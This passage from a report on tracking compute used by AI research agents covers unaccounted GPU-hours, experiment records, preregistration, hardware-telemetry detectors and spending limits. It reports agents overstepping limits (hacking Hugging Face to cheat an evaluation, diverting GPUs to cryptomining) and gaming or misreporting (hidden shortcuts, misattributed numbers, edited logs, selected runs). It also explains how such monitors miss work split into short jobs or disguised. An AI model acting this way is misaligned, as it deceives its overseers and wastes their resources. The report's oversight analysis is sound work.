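The unexplained part is 6,000 ÷ 168,000, or about 3.6%. That figure is informative only if someone measured the idle time separately. If the organisation calculates idle time by subtracting everything else from the total, the unexplained part will be zero whatever the GPUs were doing.

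The 6,000 GPU-hour gap may have innocent causes. The default listing may omit the first attempt of a job that restarted, or the records may inconsistently handle jobs that ran past the end of the week. But 6,000 GPU-hours is also enough for a substantial experiment, such as 250 repeats of Ana's 24-GPU-hour blur test, and would keep 64 GPUs busy for almost four days. The agents' whole four-day campaign in *Athanor* used about 3,100 GPU-hours, roughly half as much.

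If Dean and Larsen's projected error of about 6% is a share of all compute, about 10,000 GPU-hours could go unaccounted for on this cluster. The same percentages amount to more compute on a larger cluster. With 100,000 GPUs, 3.6% is about 600,000 GPU-hours every week.

An auditor can learn more by checking where and when the missing hours occurred. If they are a few minutes between jobs on every machine, they are probably overhead. If the same 64 GPUs are unaccounted for over four consecutive days, and their meters show heavy use, they were running unrecorded work. A person or agent could avoid that pattern by splitting the work into short pieces on different machines. This would be awkward for one large training run but fairly easy for hundreds of small tests. On Harvard's cluster, about a third of agents' jobs finished within a minute.

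A small number of unaccounted-for hours limits how much work could have gone unrecorded, but some of the 139,000 recorded hours could still have gone to an experiment that changed while keeping its old label.

METR used a similar check on events to estimate how much of the agents' activity its transcripts covered. Its investigators had a separate copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. They picked 100 of these at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but gaps in many transcripts reduced the coverage to a bit over 90% of the activity. A sample of 100 is good for estimating coverage but can easily miss something rare. If 1% of the messages concerned a particular plan, there would be a 37% chance that none of them appeared in the sample (0.99¹⁰⁰).

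### Hugging Face's reconstruction

The agents METR investigated had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The company published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

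Hugging Face recovered the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents were using, then matched the actions in those logs with its own platform's records. It therefore didn't have to take the logs on trust, which is a good answer to the claim that an agent's record is worthless as evidence.

The reconstruction was detailed enough to support some conclusions about how the agents behaved. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the action.

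Other evidence survived outside both companies. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes how outside researchers decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from public web pages. The agents had tried to delete evidence of their work, but these pages were still available more than two months later. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings, though it had not known about this list of pages.

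The reconstruction covers only the 17,600 actions Hugging Face could recover, and an unknown number may be missing. The company also brought in outside forensic specialists and put much more effort into the investigation than a university could spend on every runaway job. Arizona's concern about reconstructing agents' actions is therefore still reasonable for a cluster with a small staff.

The records were also better at showing what happened than who did it or why. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them. Hugging Face later concluded that the agent was trying to steal the evaluation's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning in OpenAI's transcripts, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.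 Both explanations involve cheating on the evaluation, but an investigator would need to know which was right to establish what the agents were working on.

A research agent that drifts from its task could be harder to detect than an intruder. Hugging Face's staff could recognise many of the agents' actions as an attack because nobody had a legitimate reason to take them. Ana's agent has permission to train small networks on her images, so if it ran an experiment she never asked for, every command could look like ordinary work.

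## Whether records show which line of research the compute served

Slurm can show Ana's group that a job used 24 GPU-hours. To establish that her agent spent them testing whether blurred training images make the classifier more robust, the group also needs records linking the job to that hypothesis. The agent can provide this link by writing down its hypothesis before the run and saving the job number beside it. In the best-documented case so far, the agent wrote down its hypothesis before the run, but its log had no place for the job number. Some compute serves several hypotheses at once, and attributing it requires an accounting rule as well as records.

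### What an experiment record has to hold

A usable record of the blur experiment would have seven fields:

| Field | Example | What is unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | blurring some training images makes the classifier more robust | why the job ran |
| Code version | the commit that the job ran | whether the program tested the hypothesis |
| Data | image set, version 3 | whether two results are comparable |
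| Settings | four blur strengths, one per GPU | which runs the job contained |
| Job number | 4111 | how much compute the experiment used |
| Result | accuracy at each strength | what the compute produced |
| Decision | keep the weakest blur, drop the rest | what the agent did because of the result |

Only the job number connects the experiment to the hours the scheduler recorded. Without it, an auditor must match experiments to jobs by time, which gets difficult once several jobs overlap. If the code version is missing, the auditor can still assign 24 GPU-hours to the blur hypothesis but can't check that the program applied any blur.

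### Ten weeks of architecture research

Safdar and Saadeldin had their agent redesign an image-recognition network under the constraint that it could compare an image's feature channels with one another but not its regions. Over about ten weeks, the agent submitted roughly 150 jobs, which used about 2,400 GPU-hours. It kept a separate code branch for each phase and committed code only for accepted hypotheses, so the rejected ones are recorded in its log instead.

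The workflow suited attribution unusually well. The agent ran one job at a time and changed one thing per hypothesis, so anyone with the group's Slurm records could probably match jobs in order to the log's time-stamped entries.

The published record doesn't show which line of research the compute served. The log's template has a field for the expected running time but none for the job number or the GPU-hours the job actually used. The paper's full list of hypotheses gives the accuracy and status of each one but not the compute spent on it.

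Dividing the compute evenly among the 111 hypotheses on the list gives 22 GPU-hours each, but that average is a very poor estimate of what each one used. The median substantial run took about 2.5 hours on one or two GPUs, while a few very long runs on ImageNet, a large image collection, used most of the compute. The longest run took about six days. If it ran on two GPUs, as jobs in that phase did, it used about 288 GPU-hours, or 12% of the total.

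The list also doesn't cover every run. With the three starting baselines and three longer validation runs, it comes to 117, but Safdar and Saadeldin count about 130 runs of five minutes or more. Rounding and repeated runs may explain the difference. Six hypothesis numbers are missing from the list, perhaps because the agent dropped those ideas before submitting anything. However, the paper's text gives eighteen hypotheses for the last phase, and the list has seventeen.

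Safdar and Saadeldin used the log the agent wrote as their main data, so their account of what it tried relies largely on the agent's own descriptions. The commits are a partial check, but only 35 of the 111 hypotheses led to one. The experiment tracker's figures would help to test the other 76. This would have been useful early on, when the agent sometimes mistook queued jobs for running ones and interpreted results that did not exist yet.

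Two details in the list show why a record needs the code version and the reason for the decision. Hypotheses H19 and H36 both set the network's depth to the same four numbers, but one reached 93.55% accuracy and the other 94.79% because the agent had changed other parts of the network in between, so the depth setting alone doesn't identify the experiment. In a later phase, hypothesis P2-H2 is marked "discarded" despite a gain of 2.77 percentage points, although the agent was instructed to keep any improvement. There may have been a good reason, but the result and the status don't reveal it.

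### Agon's records by stage and role

The system described in *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) goes further in assigning costs automatically. It runs many research projects in parallel, using agents with separate roles. During experiments, a "scientist" agent plans, "coder" agents run jobs on remote servers, and an "auditor" agent checks their work. An audit system records the time, cost, tool use and amount of context for each agent call, and attributes them to a role and a stage of research, such as proposals or experiments.

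This would show a manager that coders had become expensive, or that a step spent most of its time waiting for tools. Sun and colleagues suggest using it to adjust prompts, choose models and allocate resources. They describe it in one paragraph, but they don't test whether it attributes costs correctly, and they don't break down any project's costs by stage and role. They do give total GPU costs for two projects, $2,064 for one in robotics and $71 for one in biology. Both figures come from appendices that the paper labels as generated by Agon.

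Even a perfect breakdown of compute by stage and role would not show how much went to each hypothesis. The robotics project, for example, switched from supervised learning to reinforcement learning, but both would appear as work by coders in the experiment stage. To tell them apart, Agon would need to attach a hypothesis identifier to each call and job.

An identifier can also be attached to the wrong work. The robotics project was meant to test whether a program that chose among several weaker robot models could beat the best single model. According to Agon's account, the code contained a hidden rule that switched to the best model whenever the program had low confidence in its choice. The agents reported the higher success rates as progress for weeks. People found the rule by reading the code, and the team had to discard about ten rounds of work. A ledger would have recorded the right cost,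 stage and role for those rounds, but it would have listed them under the original hypothesis when the jobs had tested an easier one.

This story deserves some caution because Agon wrote it, but the paper's main text reports the same kind of failure. When a coder meets an obstacle, it may simplify the method without telling the scientist agent, and nobody will notice unless someone compares the code with the plan. One might look for such a change in Agon's history of experiments, but that file is not under version control.

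### Numbers from the wrong run

Agents can also break the link between records and research when they report results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) compared numbers in agents' papers with the files the agents left. The papers came from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up studies to fifteen recent scientific papers. A language model judged the 135 submissions, and 21 passed its integrity checks.

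Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the agent's files, but they belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Suppose Ana's agent reports the accuracy of an unblurred run as the result of the blur test. Anyone who traces that number will find a real job and credit its GPU-hours to the wrong hypothesis.

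Checking whether a reported number appears in the agent's files misses most misattributed numbers. In the labelled sample, this check accepted 87 to 95% of them. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares words. It takes the words around the number in the paper (C) and the words in the label and file path of each matching entry (E), and calculates

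score = (words in both C and E) ÷ (√(words in C or E) × √(words in C))

A number can score well by chance if the files contain many similar values, so the checker also scores up to ten false values close to the real one, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 for 0.8749. It certifies the number only if its score passes a threshold and beats the score of every false value.

Human annotators agreed that 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified came from the right source. But the checker certified only 23% of all the claims, and the annotators could trace most of those it didn't certify (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A failed check is therefore a reason to look at the number again, but poor evidence of misconduct. A language model doing the same task found more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

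The sample is small, and both annotators were study authors. The checker also relies on files from the agent's working directory, so it can show that the paper agrees with the files, but not that a cluster job produced them. Agents can describe their work too favorably in such files. In *Into the Unknown*, for example, one agent edited its log of attempts to state that no attempted item remained incomplete. That statement could be true even if the agent had skipped items, as long as skipped items don't count as attempted.

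Earlier evidence looked worse, with a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, finding fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases it inspected, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues. Sun and colleagues give the count as eight tasks out of ten, too few for a reliable rate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents ran hundreds of experiments and human experts reviewed the resulting papers. One complaint was that dense, hedged writing obscured "what was actually done". Even if every number in such a paper were correct, a reader couldn't tell which experiments had used its compute.

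### Dividing a shared baseline

Suppose now that all the links are in place. Ana's agent pursues two directions, A and B. Experiments for A use 30 GPU-hours and experiments for B use 10. Both compare their results with the same baseline, the unmodified classifier, which took 60 GPU-hours to train. The total is 100 GPU-hours, and there are several ways to divide it:

| Rule | A | B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
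| Keep the baseline separate | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Split the baseline equally | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Split it in proportion to direct use | 75 | 25 | 0 |

In the proportional split, A pays for three quarters of the baseline because it used three quarters of the other compute:

A = 30 + 60 × 30 ÷ (30 + 10) = 75

Splitting the baseline equally can be justified because each direction needed all of it, however few experiments followed. If A had come first, it would have used 90 GPU-hours and B would have added 10. If B had come first, it would have used 70 and A would have added 30. Averaging over the two orders gives 60 for A and 40 for B, the same as the equal split. Economists call this average the Shapley value. It can seem harsh on small projects, since B would be assigned 31 GPU-hours even if it had been a single one-hour test.

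A proportional split avoids that, but it makes A's total depend on what B does. If B's experiments grew from 10 GPU-hours to 30, A's total would fall from 75 to 60 although A had not changed. An equal split has a similar weakness, since a third direction that reused the baseline would cut A's total from 60 to 50. Cancelling A while B continues would save Ana 30 GPU-hours, and neither split gives that figure.

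It is probably best to record the baseline as a separate entry linked to both directions. Whoever publishes a total can then decide how to split the baseline, and should state the rule they used. If A were safety research and B made models more capable, the safety share would be 60% under one rule and 75% under the other, even if everybody agreed on what counts as capabilities work.

Records also have to allow links to be added later, because nobody knows in advance what a run will be used for. In Safdar and Saadeldin's study, hypothesis H30 raised accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, the equivalent of one image in 10,000. The agent accepted it, and it became the baseline for the next 14 hypotheses on the list. The run had started as a test of one small change, so a project tag written at submission could not have included its later use as a baseline.

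Similar choices arise when one run has two purposes from the start. Ana's agent might train a blurred classifier both to test robustness and to measure how much blurring slows training. If the ledger counts all 24 GPU-hours under both directions, the attributed compute will exceed the cluster's total. The agent could instead name a main purpose before the run, assign all the hours to it, and list the other purpose as a link. This is somewhat arbitrary, but the totals will match and the agent can't wait until afterwards to pick whichever purpose looks better.

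Failed runs belong in the total too, whether the program crashed or it ran properly and the idea didn't work. The agent in the architecture study rejected 76 of its 111 hypotheses, and the compute used to test those 76 was an ordinary part of the research. Leaving it out would make the total far too low.

How to attribute crashed runs is more debatable. Agon's robotics project, by its own account, failed 13 times on two servers before getting valid data for one comparison with a baseline. If the agent's code was at fault, the compute used by the crashed runs should count toward the comparison. If a server broke down, it might be fairer to count it as cluster overhead. Either way, the record should keep each crashed job's hours and final state, so that someone who prefers the other rule can recalculate the total.

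### Hypotheses written after the result

A record can have all seven fields filled in and still mislead if the agent wrote the hypothesis after seeing the results. Suppose Ana's agent tries 20 changes, none of which helps, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the agent then writes that it had expected that change to work, a reader will mistake a result that was probably luck for a confirmed prediction.

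The compute is also misattributed. The log lists one planned test, and the other 19 runs are labeled "tuning" or have no entry at all. If each run used the same amount of compute, the search used 20 times the amount recorded for that hypothesis.

*Reproducibility* (2025) uses the term postdiction for a hypothesis formed after seeing the data. This is fine as long as the record doesn't present the hypothesis as a prediction. Agents may postdict more than people do because they can try again so easily. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about studies that use agents as participants, where an extra run is almost free. GPU jobs are more expensive, but many of the agents' jobs last only a few minutes.

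Some evidence suggests that research agents select their results in this way. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise a 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned the selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. When the study removed selection that the task did not allow, little of the improvement remained. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a study of more than 25,000 runs that found untested claims in about half of the reasoning traces it analysed. Agents in that study rarely revised their beliefs when the evidence contradicted them. An agent's explanation of why it ran an experiment could therefore be sincere and detailed but still a poor guide to what the experiment tested.

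The usual remedy is preregistration, which means recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis before the experiment starts. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent did something like this when it wrote a log entry before each submission, but it could edit the log later. A commit is better, though whoever makes it can also set its date.

A cluster could make it much harder for an agent to falsely claim that it stated a hypothesis before a run. Before submitting a job, the agent would send its hypothesis, code version, settings and decision rule to a store that it can't edit. The store would record the time and return an identifier, and the scheduler would reject any job without one. Timestamps from the store and the scheduler, both outside the agent's control, would then show that the hypothesis came before the run, and the identifier would link the GPU-hours to that hypothesis.

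Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, tested a simpler version in five runs on a laptop. An agent chose its own question and committed its plans before the experiments that used them. A reviewer model from another company then checked that the plans came first and reran the study.

In one run, the agent asked whether satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands. It registered a rule in advance for when it would have to qualify a positive claim. Scrambled data produced changes as large as the real data did, which should have triggered the rule. The agent's draft presented the improvement anyway. The reviewer pointed this out, and the final paper concluded that the data had not been shown to help. In another run, the draft opened with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. Registration gave the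 reviewer a fixed text to compare the agent's findings with, but it did not stop the agent from overstating them.

It also left room for exploration, and the agents marked 54 of the 83 claims in their final papers as exploratory. Fujimura departed from a plan too, amending the study's own preregistration to count a pilot run after seeing the results of three later runs. The paper reports this as a deviation, and readers can judge it against the original plan.

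The agents' timekeeping was less dependable. In three runs, an agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds, so Fujimura took all times from records that the research agent did not write. The error is small, but it supports using the scheduler's clock to establish the order of events.

An agent could get around registration by running a quick trial, seeing that the blur helps, then registering the hypothesis and repeating the run. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a way to prevent this in studies that use language models to analyse data. Researchers fix their procedure on current models, then run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried in advance. Of six models released after the paper's own registration, four could still have produced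 a misleading result under at least one configuration, so the protection came from the commitment and not from better models. Ana could do something similar by withholding a set of test images until her agent had registered its prediction.

A cluster could also require an identifier for trial runs and let the agent register them simply as exploratory. A quick trial run made before the agent registered its prediction would then leave an entry with an earlier date. The records would also show how much compute went to exploration. If 90 of Ana's 100 GPU-hours were exploratory, her agent's registered hypotheses would account for only the other ten.

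## Whether usage data can reveal misdescribed or runaway work

The agent writes both the registered hypothesis and the job tag, and measurements of the job can sometimes contradict them. If Ana's agent tags a job "classifier-v2-eval", which should mean testing a finished model, but the GPUs show the power pattern of training, the tag is probably wrong. Measurements can also expose runaway work, in which an agent keeps repeating an action long after it has stopped being useful. They are much less useful for detecting that an agent is running the wrong experiment, because that experiment may use the hardware in the same way as the right one.

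Clusters, harnesses and billing systems already produce most of the useful signals:

| Signal | A mismatch worth checking | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | a "training" job whose GPUs are idle | slow loading of images |
| GPU memory | a small classifier that fills a large GPU | a bigger batch of images |
| Power | an "evaluation" with the power pattern of training | a brief training step within the test |
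| Network traffic | an offline experiment that contacts outside servers | a dataset download |
| Duration | a "quick test" that runs for two days | an overloaded disk |
| Failures | the same script crashing 40 times | a faulty node |
| Tool-call rate | hundreds of calls a minute | a bulk edit of many files |
| Spending | a small project with a large bill | a switch to a more expensive model |

### How a detector works

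An anomaly detector needs a baseline of ordinary measurements, a score for how far a new measurement departs from it, and a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose Ana's earlier blur runs drew 300 watts per GPU on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 10 watts. A simple score is

score = (measured power − average power) ÷ standard deviation

A new job that draws 340 watts scores 4, so the detector flags it when the threshold is 3. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch smaller departures, but it would also raise the share of ordinary jobs flagged from about 0.1% to about 2% if power readings follow a bell curve.

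*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a more elaborate detector on one GPU. A probe on the GPU's supply cable recorded its current while the GPU ran a small language model. The baseline contained only the declared work, which was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of how the current fluctuated. An isolation forest then scored each window. This model splits the data at random many times and gives a high score to any window it can separate from the rest in a few splits. Kimpson set the score threshold so that 5% of windows in a separate recording of declared work exceeded it. To avoid reacting to single odd windows, the detector raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

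Kimpson then hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside declared work. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for nearly all of those hours and generated text for only 28 minutes, which is too little to rule out several false alarms an hour during text generation.

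A detector treats whatever is in its baseline as normal. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold, the detector stopped catching one kind of hidden training altogether, and its alarms on declared work did not reveal the failure. Similarly, if Ana's agent had already drifted when her lab recorded its baseline, the drift would look normal from then on. Kimpson recommends regularly testing the detector with work that it should flag but that closely resembles the declared work.

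Baselines also go out of date. In a smaller check, Kimpson found that a baseline from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The users of a shared cluster change too. Zheng and colleagues found that agents cancel more jobs and run more very short ones than people do. A baseline from before agents arrived would therefore flag a lot of their ordinary work.

### Recognising training

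Researchers were classifying cluster jobs from hardware readings before agents became common. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) provided 3,430 labelled deep-learning jobs from a working cluster, with the task of classifying each one from about 60 seconds of GPU data. Newer studies cover more kinds of hardware and include jobs that someone has tried to disguise.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs can report every second, including utilisation, memory, power and temperature. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours in total, including training, inference, scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a random forest, combines the votes of 400 decision trees.

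Using 30 seconds of readings at a time, a classifier determined with 98.2% accuracy whether a GPU was training a model. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. It also worked well on types of GPU that were not in its training data, provided the data included a variety of others. Disguising the workload made detection harder. The detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% for the most difficult disguises when the classifier had not been trained on them.

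Training is recognisable because it involves steps that inference doesn't. After running data through the network, a training program calculates how to change the network's parameters, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass, and then applies the changes in the optimiser update. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this update stands out most in a GPU's power draw. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work on one GPU, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

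Gargiulo and Kulp used an external probe because whoever controls a machine could falsify the readings its GPUs report. A university that distrusts only its agents may not need a probe if those agents lack administrator rights.

A single power meter might cover a whole datacentre. When many GPUs train one model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that follows this rhythm even when its speed changes. The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only on simulated data. They also point out that it detects a repeating schedule, not training itself. Large batches of inference or a scientific program with a similar cycle could set it off.

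These methods could help with the ambiguous evals.py job in Dean and Larsen's sample ledger. If the power readings showed regular optimiser updates, the job was probably training something, whatever the file's name suggested. That isn't certain, because Kimpson's detector also flagged every window of a run that calculated updates and then discarded them. An auditor would still need the code to find out which model the job trained and why.

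### Recognising cryptocurrency mining

Mining uses processors to compete for payments in a digital currency, so it is profitable for anyone with free access to someone else's machines. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) proposed recognising it from counters inside the processor that record how a program executes. *Crypto-Hotwire* (2021) describes how a university looked for mining on its own machines using warnings from partner institutions, odd behaviour on individual machines, and traffic to mining pools, the servers that coordinate groups of miners.

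Looking only for busy processors works less well. *CryptoGuard* (2025), a study of cryptocurrency mining on Linux cloud machines, compared its method with a rule that flags any program using more than 10% of a processor. The rule caught at best 81.2% of the activity of one common family of miners. Miners can also evade such rules by keeping their processor use low. *CryptoGuard* therefore monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system.

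The clearest case involving an agent comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an agent model called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred across several runs, the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the agent's traces and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had diverted some of the GPUs to mining, although it hadn't been prompted to and its tasks didn't require it.

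The team notes that the first warning came from the firewall, not the training curves. GPU utilisation might not have helped either, since mining and training can both keep a GPU busy. The network traffic was suspicious because a training job did not need it, and the traces then showed that the agent was the source. If Ana's agent switched to predicting another network's mistakes, it would need no outside connection, so a firewall would not detect the switch.

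There is less evidence from scheduled research clusters. *Crypto-Hotwire* concerns a university's machines in general, and the other two cases are from commercial clouds. Rahman and Tajdari included 36 mining runs, but they mainly tested whether the classifier could tell training from everything else, not whether it could identify mining.

### The type of computation and its purpose

Hardware readings can place a job in a technical category that reveals very little about its purpose. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) examined GPU counters on Perlmutter, a large American supercomputer. They classified 81% of jobs as memory-bound, meaning that moving data limited their speed more than arithmetic did. This is useful for designing future machines, but a climate simulation and a protein study could both be memory-bound.

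The distinction between training and inference has the same limitation. A perfect training detector would classify both Ana's blur experiment and the unrequested error predictor as training. A more sensitive detector might detect the predictor's extra memory use, perhaps caused by also running the original classifier to collect that classifier's mistakes. But it would also detect larger images or a doubled batch size, which Ana might want the agent to try.

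In Kimpson's results, the detector flagged all prompt reading, which was permitted work, when the baseline left it out. An inspector can reduce such false alarms by requiring a company to declare every workload and record a sample of each in advance. Ana's lab can't do this for experiments that her agent hasn't proposed yet, and an agent limited to repeating experiments from its baseline would be of little use for research.

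Another approach is to identify the program without looking at how it uses the hardware. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024) proposed comparing a job's executable files with those that usually run under the same project. A sudden change could mean that the work had departed from the project's purpose or that someone had stolen a login. A later tool, *SIREN* (2025), collects information about a job's processes, executable files and environment. According to the SIREN paper, recognising software from its resource use can fail when the system is noisy or the program has changed in unfamiliar ways.

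Program identification would probably expose a mining program inside a job called "sweep_07". It would be less useful for detecting the error predictor. If Ana's training program is written in Python, the executable file in both experiments is the Python interpreter. A site could also fingerprint the script, but the agent edits the script for every legitimate experiment, so a changed fingerprint would be weak evidence that the job was misdescribed.

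### False alarms among a million jobs

Even a detector that could recognise misdescribed work would struggle if such work were rare. Suppose a cluster runs 1,000,000 jobs, of which 100 have a false description. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescribed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correctly described | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
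| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are true, or about 0.9%. Catching all 100 misdescribed jobs would barely improve this, because the 9,999 false alarms would remain. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 correctly described jobs (0.009%).

The same arithmetic affects published accuracy figures. About 97% of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled as training really were training, but training also made up more than 60% of their runs. With the same error rates and only 100 hidden training jobs in a million, it would produce about 99 true alarms and 30,600 false ones. Kimpson's single alarm in 8.8 hours would, at the same rate, amount to about 5,400 false alarms a day on a cluster with 2,000 GPUs.

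A 90% detection rate is also optimistic when a job's purpose is misdescribed. If the misdescribed experiments look like ordinary ones, the detector will flag them at the same 1% rate as everything else. It would find about one of the 100, as many as staff would find by checking 10,000 jobs at random.

A second check can remove most false alarms. If a second detector with the same error rates examined the 10,089 flagged jobs, it would keep 81 of the true alarms and about 100 of the false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be true. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Two detectors that both use hardware measurements would probably make related ones, because a larger batch size can change power and memory use together. Comparing flagged jobs with the agent's trace or code would be a better second check.

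Evidence can also build up over time. Kimpson and colleagues gave each five-minute window of power data a value *p*, roughly the share of ordinary windows with a score at least as high. They converted it into a multiplier:

multiplier = 1 ÷ (2 × √*p*)

They multiplied these together as the windows arrived and raised an alarm when the product exceeded 1,000. A suspicious window with *p* = 0.01 has a multiplier of 5, so five in a row are enough (5⁵ = 3,125). A typical window with *p* = 0.5 has a multiplier of about 0.7, which lowers the product. In simulations of 2,000 days without a large hidden training run, this method raised three false alarms. Flagging every window that passed a 1% threshold would have produced about three false alarms a day.

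The method works much better for long training runs than for agents' experiments, many of which finish too quickly to fill one window. An auditor could combine evidence across all of an agent's jobs, but only if the records identified the agent.

### Snowflake's review of flagged sessions

Data from a real company show a similar excess of false alarms. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis software, built a detector that reads the ordered sequence of an agent's requests, tool calls and results. Its staff reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in the company's internal data:

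| Outcome of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if every unresolved case were real, only 49 of the 610 alarms (8%) would be correct. Most of the flagged sessions were legitimate tasks that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Reviewers had to check the original request and evidence of what the user was authorised to do. Snowflake concluded that "Mechanism and model confidence were poor substitutes for context."

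These are Snowflake's own figures, and the detector was meant to find people using agents for cyber misuse, not research that had drifted from its goal. Some confirmed cases involved agents going beyond what the user had apparently asked for, but Snowflake says the detector isn't designed to find such behaviour in general. Snowflake also says the results don't represent accuracy in production. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it can't measure how many cases the detector missed. Snowflake doesn't report the total number of sessions examined, which is needed to calculate the false-positive rate.

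Confirming that research has drifted from its brief might be even harder. A reviewer can often establish whether a user had permission to scan a server. But it takes judgement to decide whether an experiment on predicting mistakes falls within a brief to improve a classifier, and Ana herself might not be sure.

### Spending limits and runaway agents

Runaway agents are easier to catch because they often do far too much of something a computer can count. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports a case from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to online services in less than an hour. The loop ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions that were under way.

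That is at least 250 calls a minute at an average of about $3.30 each. A limit of 500 calls an hour would have stopped the agent after about two minutes, for less than $1,700. Enforcing the limit would not have required knowing what the calls were for or whether the agent had described its work accurately.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends alerts for illogical sequences of tool calls and for sudden jumps in the ratio of input to output tokens. The second alert might miss a loop that repeated one ordinary call thousands of times, since the ratio could stay the same, but a count of calls would catch it. Counting failures would catch an agent that kept resubmitting a broken script, even if each attempt crashed too quickly to use much compute.

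Spending limits work only if spending data arrive in time. InfoQ (2026) explains that Amazon's cloud logs a call to a model within minutes, but the call's cost appears in the billing data about a day later. Automatic budget controls wait for the billing data to refresh. In a discussion of a $14,000 bill, one practitioner estimated that someone with a stolen key could run up the whole amount before the controls took effect. The accounting agent's loop would also have finished long before its cost appeared in billing data that lagged by a day. If the loop had continued at the same rate for 24 hours, it would have cost about $1.2 million.

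Organisations can avoid most of this delay by setting alerts on calls or on the creation of new machines, and estimating the cost from a price list. They can also monitor each service separately, so that they notice a jump in model use that would be hard to see in the total bill. On a research cluster, Slurm measures GPU-hours itself and can enforce a limit without waiting for a bill.

None of these limits would stop Ana's agent from running the error predictor. The blur test and the predictor each use 24 GPU-hours, about $84 at the price reported in *Athanor*, so both fit within her budget of 500 GPU-hours. The agent could use the entire budget on experiments she never asked for without crossing a limit. Smaller budgets would help somewhat. If Ana allowed 30 GPU-hours for each registered hypothesis, an agent that charged other experiments of this size to the blur test could finish the first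 one unnoticed, but it would run out during the second and have to ask for more.

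## How much of the record people can check

If Ana's agent runs out of budget and asks for more, she can read its log before she decides. An organisation with thousands of agents can't read every log, because the agents write faster than its staff can read. Its staff can check a random sample and have AI models read the rest. A sample is good for measuring common errors but will usually miss rare ones. The models may make the same mistakes as the agents they are checking.

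### Anthropic's monitoring in August 2026

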